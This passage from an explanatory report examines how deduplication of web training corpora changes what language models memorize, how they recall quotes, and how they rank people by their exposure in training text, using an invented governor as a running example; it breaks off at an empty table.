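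Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested whether copy counts carry such a signal. They used DCLM-baseline, a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens that still contains many near-copies because its builders removed copies from each shard separately. They drew 138-billion-token samples from it in different ways and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each. The table gives the models' average score on 22 tasks and their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives about 25.

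| How they drew the sample | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of copies, so that the sample was as repetitive as the corpus | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy per group, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| A random sample of the corpus as it was | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy each of documents with at least seven copies | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy each of documents that ranked high on both copy count and a quality rating | 46.1 | 46.0 |

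The random sample of the whole corpus was so small compared with the corpus that it contained few repeats, but a document with many copies was more likely to be included. This sample beat the one with one copy per group, which suggests that heavily copied documents in this corpus were better than average. The first row shows that training on the copies hurt the model badly. These results therefore support using the number of copies to choose documents, but give little reason to train on every copy. When the researchers had less text to choose from, some repetition of the best documents worked better than none.

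Like the benchmark results for FineWeb2, these scores measure only general ability. DCLM-baseline had also passed strict quality filters, so a heavily copied page in it may be a good encyclopedia article or a clear set of instructions rather than a report of a governor's remark.

Fang and colleagues also found that ten passes over DCLM-baseline could beat a single pass over a less strictly filtered corpus ten times as large, provided they adjusted the training settings. With ten passes, the model trains on every story in the corpus ten times as often as with one, so the Marsh story's share of the training text doesn't change.

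### Matching by meaning

MinHash can't find a rewrite, so some developers add a step that compares meaning. A separate model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. The software then scores how close two lists are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

In *CuraWeb*, Li and colleagues used both methods on an English web corpus. MinHash reduced 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and matching by meaning reduced those to 6.42 billion. The second step caught pages that shared a template but had different details, such as salary calculators for different states. It also caught later crawls of the same page that had changed just enough that MinHash did not match them.

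Matching documents by meaning often flags pairs that aren't duplicates. GPT-4o judged that 37.5% of pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99 weren't duplicates, and neither were 85% of pairs between 0.90 and 0.92. Li and colleagues therefore require more than one match before deleting a document. Each match adds 2 to 8 points, depending on its strength, and the software deletes the document only if its total is above 10. This lowered the error rate for the closest pairs to 28%.

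Under the points system, one match is never enough to remove an article. If only one newsroom rewrites the Marsh story, both versions stay, but if five do, most of the versions may be removed. This assumes the rewrites' embeddings are similar enough to count as matches, which Li and colleagues didn't test on news.

A strict version of this method might also delete independent reports that confirm the original, along with the copies. Metales and colleagues found that embedding models rated independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original as rewrites of it.

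*MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models for phones and similar devices, describes a stricter rule that removes near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.92. The developers applied this rule and exact matching to a mixture of well-known corpora that other teams had already cleaned. The two methods still removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because several of the corpora came from Common Crawl and overlapped. Combining such corpora without deduplicating them again can bring back copies that each team had removed. It is hard to judge from *CuraWeb*'s error rates how many of the deletions were mistakes, because the same similarity score means different things in different embedding models.

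### What recent open models do

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of deduplication, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its models' training data. The institute started with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies, which made up two-thirds of the total, left 12.8 billion, and MinHash reduced that to 9.8 billion. A third step deleted extra occurrences of any passage of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words, which removed 14% of the remaining text. This step is the most likely to catch a wire story surrounded by different sidebars, because it works even when the rest of the pages differ.

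The developers acknowledge that removing copies discards the information in copy counts, which they call a weak sign of quality. They instead repeat documents according to an automatic quality rating, with up to seven repeats for the best documents in each topic. The final mixture contains only about a third of the web documents that survived cleaning. A reprinted story may therefore appear several times if the software rates its prose highly, or it may be left out entirely.

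Olmo 3's cleaning could also miss near-copies in different shards, because the developers ran MinHash separately within each of 32 shards and the search for repeated passages within each of 57. They don't report how many near-copies survived both steps.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single process for removing copies from the whole training mixture. After exact matching, MinHash picks out candidate pairs of documents, and a more precise check counts the insertions, deletions and replacements of words or word pieces needed to turn one into the other. If two documents are close enough, the software removes the one from the lower-priority source or with the lower quality. The developers accept some wrong deletions so that the process runs faster and catches more copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* leaves more of the choice to users. Its software can keep every copy and label it with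 its group and the group's size, which would let a researcher train one model with the reprints and another without them.

Outsiders know much less about the biggest commercial models. Penedo and colleagues describe data preparation as a closely guarded trade secret and note that even Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose parameters anyone can download, came without their training data.

### One story with 300 copies

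An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A hundred websites carry a 600-word story, and Common Crawl collects each page in three snapshots, making 300 copies. Each copy differs from the others by at least a word or two, so exact matching removes none. The middle column assumes the pages contain almost nothing but the story. The last column assumes each site adds 150 words of its own, which stay the same across crawls. All rows use FineWeb's MinHash settings except the Olmo 3 row, which assumes that copies fall into shards at random.

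| Policy | Copies if pages hold only the story | Copies if each site adds 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 300 | 300 |
| Clean each snapshot separately (FineWeb) | 3 | About 27 |
| Clean all snapshots together | 1 | About 9 |
| Clean together, then repeat by the hand-picked weights (K2-V2) | 8 | About 32 |
| Clean together, then repeat by filter results (FineWeb2) | 1–10 | About 9–90 |
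| Clean together, then match by meaning (CuraWeb) | 1 | About 1 |
| Clean in shards (Olmo 3, before choosing and repeating by quality) | About 25 | At most 57 |

The K2-V2 figure of 32 shows how matching errors and repetition can together increase the number of copies. About eight of the hundred sites match no other site. The three crawls of each still match one another, so each site forms a separate group of three, which the scheme repeats three times. These eight groups contribute 24 copies in total, while the main group of about 276 contributes 8.

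The table omits Xgen-small because its report doesn't give the number of versions kept per group. It also omits rewrites. If ten more newsrooms had reworded the story, every policy that relies only on matching text would keep at least ten more documents.

How often a story appears in training also depends on how much of the corpus is used. A training run that draws 350 billion tokens at random from a corpus of 20 trillion, as some of FineWeb's test runs did, has a less than 2% chance of including any given document. Even with 27 copies in the corpus, the story would appear on average about once every two such runs, while training on the whole corpus would include all 27 copies.

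## Do models memorize widely reprinted quotes?

Language models can recite some quotes from famous people word for word, and the more often a passage occurs in the training text, the more likely a model is to recite it. It's much less clear how many times a quote must occur before a model can recite it, or whether ordinary reprinting produces that many copies.

### How researchers test for memorization

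The usual test gives a model the start of a passage from its training text and checks whether the model continues it exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call the next 50 tokens of the passage, about 25 words in their data, extractable if the model reproduces them by picking the most likely token at every step.

Models can complete number sequences and stock phrases that they never trained on, so a match doesn't prove memorization. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training text. It completed about 6% of the passages, while a model of similar size that had trained on them completed 40%.

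The completion test gives a yes or a no, but chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead compute the probability that a model would produce the exact continuation:

p = P(token 1 | opening) × P(token 2 | opening, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | opening, tokens 1–49)

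A product of 50 such numbers is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to 1. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

Both tests suit long passages better than soundbites. Odile Marsh's remark, "Half the lakes in this state are dead", is eight words long, so a 50-token test would also cover the sentences around it. If newspapers cut or reworded those sentences, a model could fail the test even though it had memorized the quote. On a shorter test, a model could pass without having memorized the quote, since it can complete a short sentence by luck.

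### What the early experiments found

Lee and colleagues (2021) trained language models on a web corpus with and without its repeated text. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication, reports that they found removing repeated passages reduced word-for-word memorization about tenfold.

Carlini and colleagues then measured how memorization grows with the number of copies. They used the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters and trained on the Pile, a public collection of books, web pages and code. They sorted passages by how often each occurred, from 2 to about 900 times, and tested 1,000 passages from each group. The models rarely recited passages with only a few copies. From there, the share they recited rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies:

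share recited ≈ a + b · log(copies)

The values of a and b depend on the model and the prompts. Going from 5 copies to 50 adds as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500, and the step from 2 copies to 3 adds 16 times as much as the step from 39 to 40. So the fortieth reprint of the Marsh story would add little by itself, though all forty together could add a lot. The formula describes averages over many passages and can't be used to predict whether a model will memorize a single quote.

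Larger models memorized more, with a tenfold increase in size adding 19 percentage points to the share of text they recited. One prompt came from a page of quotations and broke off in the middle of a saying about new ideas. The largest model reproduced the rest of the saying and its attribution to William James. A model less than half that size got the next few words right, then made up an ending and credited George Bernard Shaw. The smallest model kept repeating a phrase about being a man of principle.

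The largest model also recited more of the test passages when the prompt included more of the original text, from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450. A student who asks a chatbot about the lakes in Marsh's state supplies none of the original article, so the model may not recite the quote even if it has memorized it.

The T5 models, which learn to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, didn't follow the trend as neatly. One with 3 billion parameters perfectly restored only 3.5% of passages that had 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size recited 53.6%. The T5 models also did better on passages with 138 to 158 copies than on those with 159 to 196. Carlini and colleagues found that most of the text in the 138-to-158 group was blank space, which is easy to predict.

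Carlini and colleagues also retested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, the model trained on all the text reproduced 3.6%, and the one trained without repeated passages reproduced 1.2%. Above about 100 occurrences, deduplication no longer helped. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the deduplication software had missed some near-copies. If it misses 8% of pages, as in the earlier example with long sidebars, about 32 of 400 pages would remain.

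Deduplication can also miss quotes that appear in separately written articles. Reports of one press conference may share little except the president's words, so software that compares whole documents won't match them. Olmo 3's search for repeated passages would miss most quotes too, because they are shorter than its minimum length. Deduplication therefore probably works less well on a famous person's quotes than on the agency stories that first carried them.

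### Copies that differ by a few words

Client papers edit agency stories, so many of the copies aren't exact. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such near-copies add to memorization. They generated passages of 100 tokens and further trained four small models on each passage together with altered versions of it. Then they checked how reliably they could tell from the models' probabilities which passages had been in the training text, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

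| How the copy differs from the original | Exact copies that one altered copy is worth |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

*Merlin* gives the value of a near-copy as about 0.8. Shilov and colleagues write "as much as 0.8", so this figure is close to the top of the range rather than typical.

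Suppose one paper prints the Marsh story exactly as the agency sent it and thirty-nine others each change a tenth of the words. If the values in the table hold for that many copies, the forty versions would have the same effect on memorization as 24 to 26 exact copies. Five complete paraphrases would have the effect of about 0.7 to 1.7 exact copies. But newsrooms that reword a story usually leave the quotation unchanged, so each rewrite may count as another exact copy of the quote.

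Shared wording explained most of the effect. The paraphrases that kept more of the original's word sequences added more to memorization. A copy garbled by replacing 15 tokens with random ones still counted for 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases.

More capable models may behave differently. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models improve. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may memorize meaning more than theirs did. Both findings can be right, because Kazdan and colleagues study what a model learns from a document in general. A Spanish translation might teach a model what Marsh said about the lakes, but it doesn't contain her English words.

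### Why one measure gives the opposite result

Zhang and colleagues, who defined counterfactual memorization, found a correlation of −0.39 between an article's memorization score and its number of near-duplicates in RealNews, a collection of news articles. A naive reading is that models memorize widely copied news less.

But the score compares models trained with an article to models trained without it, and the second group can still learn from near-copies. Since each model trained on a random quarter of the documents, the chance that it trained on at least one of an article's n near-copies is

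1 − 0.75ⁿ

The figure is 25% for one near-copy, 94% for ten and almost 100% for thirty-nine. The two groups barely differ with that many copies, so a low score doesn't mean that the models can't recite the story.

### Mark Zuckerberg's quotes in a book published after training

The most direct evidence about a famous person's quotes comes from a check Cooper and colleagues ran to make sure their method wouldn't flag text the models had never trained on. They applied the method to four books published in 2025, after the release of all 14 models in the study. None of the models could reproduce any passage unique to those books.

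One of the books, *Careless People*, did have several passages that scored above the threshold. Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir of working at Facebook opens with a line from *The Great Gatsby* and quotes Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues confirmed that many of these quotes came from Facebook posts that had already spread widely on social media and in online newspapers.

One widely reprinted quote is Zuckerberg's 2016 post about a SpaceX rocket that exploded with a satellite meant to provide internet access in Africa. The prompt was Wynn-Williams's lead-in and the opening words of the post. Meta's Llama 1 65B gave the next 50 tokens a 13.5% chance, so it would reproduce them about once in seven tries. The table compares this with other passages. The last column shows the average probability per token that would give the same overall probability.

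| Passage | Model | Chance of the exact continuation | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg on the rocket explosion | Llama 1 65B | 13.5% | 96% |
| *The Great Gatsby*, quoted at the start of the memoir | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8% | 93% |
| Lowest score that counts as memorized | – | 0.1% | 87% |
| Zuckerberg on the attack on *Charlie Hebdo* | Llama 1 65B | 0.02% | 84% |
| Most predictable passage in a new novel, apart from the copyright notice | Llama 3.1 70B | About 1 in 10 quadrillion | About 50% |

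The *Charlie Hebdo* post falls below the threshold, but the model still gave it a far higher probability than Llama 3.1 gave any new passage in the novel. The threshold is deliberately strict, and the model had probably retained part of the post. The models could also reproduce part of a widely quoted press statement in which Facebook denied that it had used research on people's emotional state to target ads.

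Wynn-Williams's lead-in was new, so the models couldn't have been relying on the opening of a particular news article. They needed only a few words from the quote to recall the rest, so models can evidently recall a quote without the text of the stories that carried it.

These examples don't prove that copying caused the memorization, or that newspapers did more of the copying than social media. To show that, researchers would need to compare widely copied quotes with similar ones that few people repeated, and know how often each appeared in the training text. Outsiders can't count this for Llama because most details of its training data are unknown.

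A related test gives stronger evidence that copying leads to memorization. Microsoft didn't train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books. Cooper and colleagues found that it couldn't reproduce Ta-Nehisi Coates's own sentences from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it could reproduce passages he quotes from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, a 1962 speech by Malcolm X and the King James Bible. The researchers easily found every passage they had extracted from Phi 4, across several books, in more than one place online. Nearly all the other models could reproduce the same passages. The models come from different companies, so the simplest explanation is that these quotes are common in the web text they all trained on.

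### Quotes from New York Times articles

In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI for training on its articles without permission. According to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, the lawsuit included a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduced large parts of Times articles when given their opening sentences. The examples come from one side in a lawsuit, so they can't show how often GPT-4 does this. They also can't show whether GPT-4 learned an article from the Times's own website or from copies elsewhere.

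In *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition*, Su, Vellore and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could produce quotes from Times articles without being given any of the articles' text. They began with 3,723 articles and kept those from which a commercial model had repeatedly reproduced a sentence exactly or almost exactly. This left 146 articles for one model and 32 for another. They then gave each model only a summary of an article, without its title, author or year, and asked for a new article in the style of the Times.

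The first model produced quotes from the original for 45 of its 146 articles, and the second for 13 of its 32. Su and colleagues suggest that a model may know a public figure's quote whether or not it trained on the Times article containing it. The proportions are presumably lower for Times articles in general, since these were the few that the models could partly recall. A summary can also reveal some of what a person said.

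Still, this is closer to how people use chatbots than a test that supplies the first half of a passage. The models could reproduce more than a fifth of the sentences in some articles, but none of those articles contained a quote that a model had produced from the summary alone. This fits the evidence from the Zuckerberg posts that models can retain a quote separately from any one article.

### How many copies does a quote need?

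*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) looked for traces of repetition using exact copy counts. The developers of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models published their training text, and a public index counts how often each sentence occurs in it. Nik Khah tested whether the models predicted a sentence better if they had trained on more copies of it, rather than whether they could recite it. This should detect weaker memories than a test that requires 50 correct tokens.

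Nik Khah found almost no sign that a small OLMo-2 model had memorized ordinary sentences from the middle of six novels. The test scored how often the model predicted a real sentence more easily than an altered version, mainly one with a single word changed. Chance would give a score of 0.5. The model scored 0.66 on sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 on those with 100 to 999, so the score didn't rise with more copies. It scored 0.83 on twelve famous lines, which typically had about 1,200 copies.

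Famous lines may be easier to predict for reasons other than how often they were copied, such as their style or the many texts that allude to them. To separate the number of copies from the qualities of a sentence, Nik Khah gave the same 747 ordinary sentences to an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size. If copies matter, each model should predict sentences relatively better when they were more common in its own training text. The models did so only slightly, with a rank correlation of about −0.08, where −1 would mean that more copies always made a sentence easier to predict and 0 would mean no relationship.

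The same comparison doesn't work for the famous lines, because they are common in both collections. But one result suggests that copying plays a part. All three OLMo-2 models gave a higher probability to the famous lines than to versions with a word or two changed, and the gap grew with the size of the model. On average, the original's tokens were 1.7 times as probable as the altered version's in the smallest model and 2.5 times as probable in the largest. The lines' fame doesn't vary with model size, so the growth looks like memorization. However, the test used only twelve lines, none of them from recent news.

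This seems to conflict with the result from Carlini and colleagues, whose model recited over half of the passages that had 100 copies. The difference may come from the prompts, since Carlini's team supplied 150 tokens of preceding text, while Nik Khah tested isolated sentences of 10 to 16 words. Many heavily copied passages in the Pile also come from documents such as software licences, where the surrounding text is the same every time. The text around a news quote varies between articles, so a long prompt from one article may help the model less.

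News outlets rarely reprint a remark a thousand times. Even a chain of about 180 outlets, which would be unusually long by the counts of Metales and colleagues, falls far short. Repeated crawls add to the total, and deduplication reduces it. A remark that reaches a thousand copies has probably done so over years, as later articles, books and websites quoted it. Obama's 2004 speech fits this pattern much better than a governor's comment after a debate.

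The number needed may be lower for the largest commercial models, because memorization grows with size and Nik Khah's largest model had 13 billion parameters. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) measured this growth in models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A model ten times as large memorized about 2.5 to 7 times as many passages, depending on the kind of text.

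### Why copy counts aren't enough

Borkar and colleagues also showed that models easily memorize some text even without duplicates in the training data. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller collection of text. They built a classifier to predict, before fine-tuning began, which passages a model would memorize. Its inputs included the probability the existing model assigned to a passage and how much a single training step on the passage raised that probability.

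In their main experiments, the researchers removed duplicates from the classifier's data so that it couldn't rely on copy counts. In most of the collections they tried, it still ranked a memorized passage above an unmemorized one at least 90% of the time. On ordinary web text, one of the models memorized about 150 of every million passages, and 95% of these were in the 1% that the classifier ranked most at risk. When the researchers left the duplicates in, copy counts and a simple measure of the text's repetitiveness were enough to predict memorization well in chat logs, and fairly well in emails for two of the three model families.

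Pretraining may work differently, since researchers have found it hard to predict what a model will memorize during it. If the pattern carries over to pretraining, two quotes with the same number of copies could have very different chances of being memorized. A politician's slogan that resembles many earlier speeches might need fewer copies to be memorized than an odd remark about dead lakes.

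## Does heavier coverage change how a model ranks people?

A model can rank someone as important even if it can't recite anything they said. Researchers have found that models rank people roughly by how often the training text mentions them. Researchers don't know how much reprints contribute to this, because famous people attract more original reporting as well as more copying.

### Counting how often a corpus mentions someone

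To count how often a person's name appears in a model's training text, researchers need access to that text and a fast way to search it. Infini-gram, a widely used tool, lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there, much like a dictionary. All occurrences of "Odile Marsh" are therefore next to one another in the list, and the program can count them by finding the first and last.

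This gives an exact count of a phrase, but not of mentions of a person. A news story usually gives a governor's full name once and then uses "Marsh", "the governor" or "she", which a search for the full name misses. A search that includes "Marsh" also finds other people with that surname and, if it ignores capital letters, the common noun "marsh".

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often name searches find passages about the right entity. It labelled the people, places and other entities mentioned in English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's links and software that works out what a name or pronoun refers to. It then compared these labels with ordinary name searches, using a language model to judge whether the passages found were about the right entity. Across all the results for each entity, searches for exact names were right 84% of the time. Searches that ignored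 capitals and included aliases were right only 27% of the time, since a word like "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal. With the paper's own labels, at least 97% of the passages were right.

### How two OLMo models rank people

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared how often entities are mentioned in training data with how models rank their popularity. They indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two open models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B (about 7 and 32 billion parameters). From Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, they drew 5,000 random entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products). They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the most mentions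 and the 200 with the fewest, 2,000 in total.

They asked the models about popularity in two ways:

- **Scores.** The model rated each entity from 0 to 1,000. The researchers asked three times and averaged the answers.
- **Pairs.** The model chose the more popular of two entities and briefly explained why. The researchers asked three times and took the majority answer. They turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength s so that A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B).

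Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to December 2024 served as an outside measure of popularity. The table shows how closely each ranking of people matched the ranking by exposure, using Spearman rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean exactly the same order.

| Ranking | All 400 people | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
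| Smaller model, scores | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Smaller model, pairs | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Larger model, scores | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, pairs | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The figures for all 400 people are high partly because the sample leaves out everyone in the middle. A ranking that put the 200 most-mentioned people above the 200 least-mentioned, but was random within each group, would have a correlation of 0.75. Most of the larger model's 0.84 therefore reflects its ability to tell well-known people from obscure ones. For questions about prominent people, the more relevant figure is 0.60, which is still a fairly strong correlation.

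A model's ranking of prominent people depends heavily on how the question is asked. Among the most-mentioned people, the larger model's correlation was 0.60 when it compared people in pairs but only 0.13 when it scored them.

### Do the models follow the corpus or Wikipedia?

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments match exposure more closely than they match Wikipedia popularity. Their main table doesn't test this, because it compares every ranking with exposure and doesn't give the correlation between the models' rankings and Wikipedia page views. In that table, the larger model's ranking of people had a correlation of 0.84 with exposure, slightly higher than the 0.82 for Wikipedia's ranking.

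The missing correlation could be almost anything. If M is the model's ranking, E exposure and W page views, then r(M,W) must lie in the range

r(M,E) · r(W,E) ± √[(1 − r(M,E)²)(1 − r(W,E)²)]

For the larger model's pairwise ranking of people, the match with page views could be anywhere from 0.37 to almost 1. The ranking might match page views nearly perfectly, or much less closely than it matches exposure.

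The table does support a weaker claim. The larger model's pairwise ranking seems to contain some information about the training text that page views lack. It matched exposure better than page views did for all five types of entity, which couldn't happen if page views were the only thing linking the ranking to exposure. But for people the margin is less than 0.02, which could easily be chance in a sample of 400. The smaller model's pairwise ranking did worse than page views for three of the five types.

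Even with the missing correlation, the study couldn't isolate the effect of copying, because fame itself increases coverage. When someone wins an election, reporters write more stories about them, editors reprint more of those stories and more people look them up on Wikipedia. All the measures would rise together even if the reprints had no effect on the model. The model could also learn that someone is famous from what the articles contain, such as an account of a landslide victory, rather than from how many there are.

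The counts also come from text that the OLMo developers had already deduplicated, so they probably include few of the original reprints. Where any reprints remained, Mozafari and colleagues counted each mention in them separately.

A model can reasonably rank people by exposure when the question is who is more popular, but doing so is a mistake when the question is about something else.

### When fame shouldn't affect the answer

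In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence that exposure can affect such answers. They trained small models of 163 million parameters on ordinary text and artificial sentences that stated correct comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. During training, they checked what best predicted the models' answers.

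When the artificial sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models went through three phases. They first tended to choose the country they had seen more often, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the larger one. Choosing the country seen more often has some basis, because larger countries tend to get more mentions.

The researchers then chose ordinary text that mentioned every country about equally often. The early preference for often-mentioned countries became much weaker, and it almost disappeared when they also evened out the artificial sentences. They found the same pattern for comparisons of countries' economies. With the original, uneven text, some preference remained even late in training, as the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more-mentioned country.

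Chan and colleagues also found the phases in the same order in the OLMo-2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, although not every phase appeared for every model and task. Their experiments changed the number of mentions of a country, and those mentions came from many different texts. Nobody has shown that a hundred reprints of one text would have the same effect.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether fame misleads models on multiple-choice questions. They gave 22 open models questions with four options, keeping each question and its right answer the same while varying the popularity of the wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. In the "popular trap", every wrong answer is more popular than the right one.

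They report a strong negative correlation in the trap between choosing correctly and the popularity of the chosen option, averaging −0.86 on one set of questions. But this is largely a result of the design. The right answer is always the least popular option, so every mistake is a choice of something more popular, even for a model that guesses at random. Accuracy is a better test, because it should fall if famous wrong answers are more tempting:

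| Model | Random wrong answers | More popular wrong answers | Less popular wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The four open models in the table did about as well or better in the trap. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a globally famous name with little connection to the question can be easy to rule out. The two commercial models provide stronger evidence that popularity misleads models, since they lost 6 to 7 percentage points. Oddly, the effect shows up in the more capable models, and the study doesn't explain why. Page views also measure exposure only indirectly.

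### Frequency and factual recall

How often a person appears in the training data also affects how much a model knows about them. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2023 papers that established this pattern. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on factual questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents mentioning the relevant entity. Mallen and colleagues found that models' memory was reliable only for popular entities, and that they needed to look up information about the rest.

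Smith and colleagues then tried to predict recall from two numbers, the size of the model and the amount written about a topic. They asked models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted the formula

quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The two numbers explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. A simpler straight-line fit put the gain from ten times as many works at about 0.08 on the quality scale. S counts distinct works and not copies, and it's a stand-in for the unknown number in the training data.

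Researchers can count coverage more directly when a model's training data is public. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that contained both names in it, such as "Paris" and "France" for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact.

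The average relationship is very strong, but it predicts individual facts much less well. In English, the best rule was to expect the model to recall any fact found in at least 108 documents, which was right 82% of the time. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so assuming that it recalled all of them would have worked almost as well.

Gottesman and colleagues trained models on their labelled copy of Wikipedia and tested them on questions that each linked two entities. The number of passages mentioning both entities tracked accuracy better than page views or the number of passages mentioning either one. If this carries over to news, forty reprints of the Marsh story should help a model connect her with the state's lakes, but they won't help it learn where she was born. Forty different stories about her would cover many more facts.

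The pattern also appears in more recent commercial models. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list everything they knew about an entity and compared the lists with facts from Wikipedia and other websites. They divided entities into three groups by popularity and tested 200 from each. GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the reference facts about the least popular group, 29% for the middle group and 39% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 26% to 36%, and Llama 4 Scout stayed between 6% and 8% with no clear trend.

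Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata. This reflects exposure less closely than page views do, because volunteers can write a detailed entry for someone the press ignores. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, twice as many as for any other type of entity. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model withheld information it had learned, perhaps because of safety training, so a person's absence from an answer needn't mean that the training text rarely mentioned them.

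Another study, *MemoReason* (2026), found no clear effect of frequency. It compared how well an OLMo-3 model answered questions about documents with real names and with invented ones. If the model relied more on its memory of often-mentioned names, replacing them should have reduced its accuracy more. Across 100 documents, the correlation between the names' frequency and the loss of accuracy was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). The study averaged frequency over all the names in a document, which may have hidden an effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a heavily covered person always has a larger influence on a model's answers.

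### Does the famous person get the credit?

People often credit a clever remark to someone more famous than its author. If language models do the same, a model trained on heavy coverage of a politician or film star could credit that person with other people's words, as well as recall the person's own words more easily.

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models isolated quotes and asked who wrote them. The researchers mainly wanted to compare authors by race and gender, so they matched the groups on fame, measured by the logarithm of the number of Google results for an author's name. For each author in the smallest group, they found authors of similar fame in the other groups and used the same number of quotes from each. One of the datasets has 7,964 quotes by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women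 and white men.

They also used Infini-gram to count the authors' names in Dolma, an open training corpus. The logarithms of the Google and Dolma counts had a correlation of 0.85 in this dataset and 0.77 in a second one. Google results are therefore a reasonable guide to exposure here, although a common name can inflate both counts.

Even the best models named the right author only about a quarter of the time (26.7% for GPT-5.1). Every model was more accurate for more famous authors. Among equally famous authors, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were still about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group. In a check of part of the dataset, exact quotes appeared online with their authors' names about equally often in all four groups. So something besides the amount of exposure seems to affect whom the models credit, though it's unclear what.

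None of this shows that models tend to misattribute quotes to famous people. A model that fails to identify the source of an obscure author's quote might name a celebrity, name someone equally obscure or answer "I don't know". Berman and colleagues mention that a model may guess from the kind of thing an author would say, but they don't report who was named in the wrong answers.

Their data could show whether GPT-5.1 tends to credit quotes to people more famous than the real authors. The model gave no author for about 13% of the quotes, so it named the wrong person for about 60%, or nearly 4,800 quotes each time it went through the dataset. Comparing the fame of those people with the fame of the real authors would require a baseline, because famous writers also have more quotes to their names and are a sensible guess for that reason alone.

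### Ranking by stories or by copies

No published study appears to have tested whether models rank people by the number of distinct stories about them or by the number of copies. The two counts usually rise together, so the useful cases are pairs of people for whom they disagree. Here is an invented pair, in which each article mentions the governor once:

| Governor | Distinct stories | Copies of each | Total mentions |
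|---|---|---|---|
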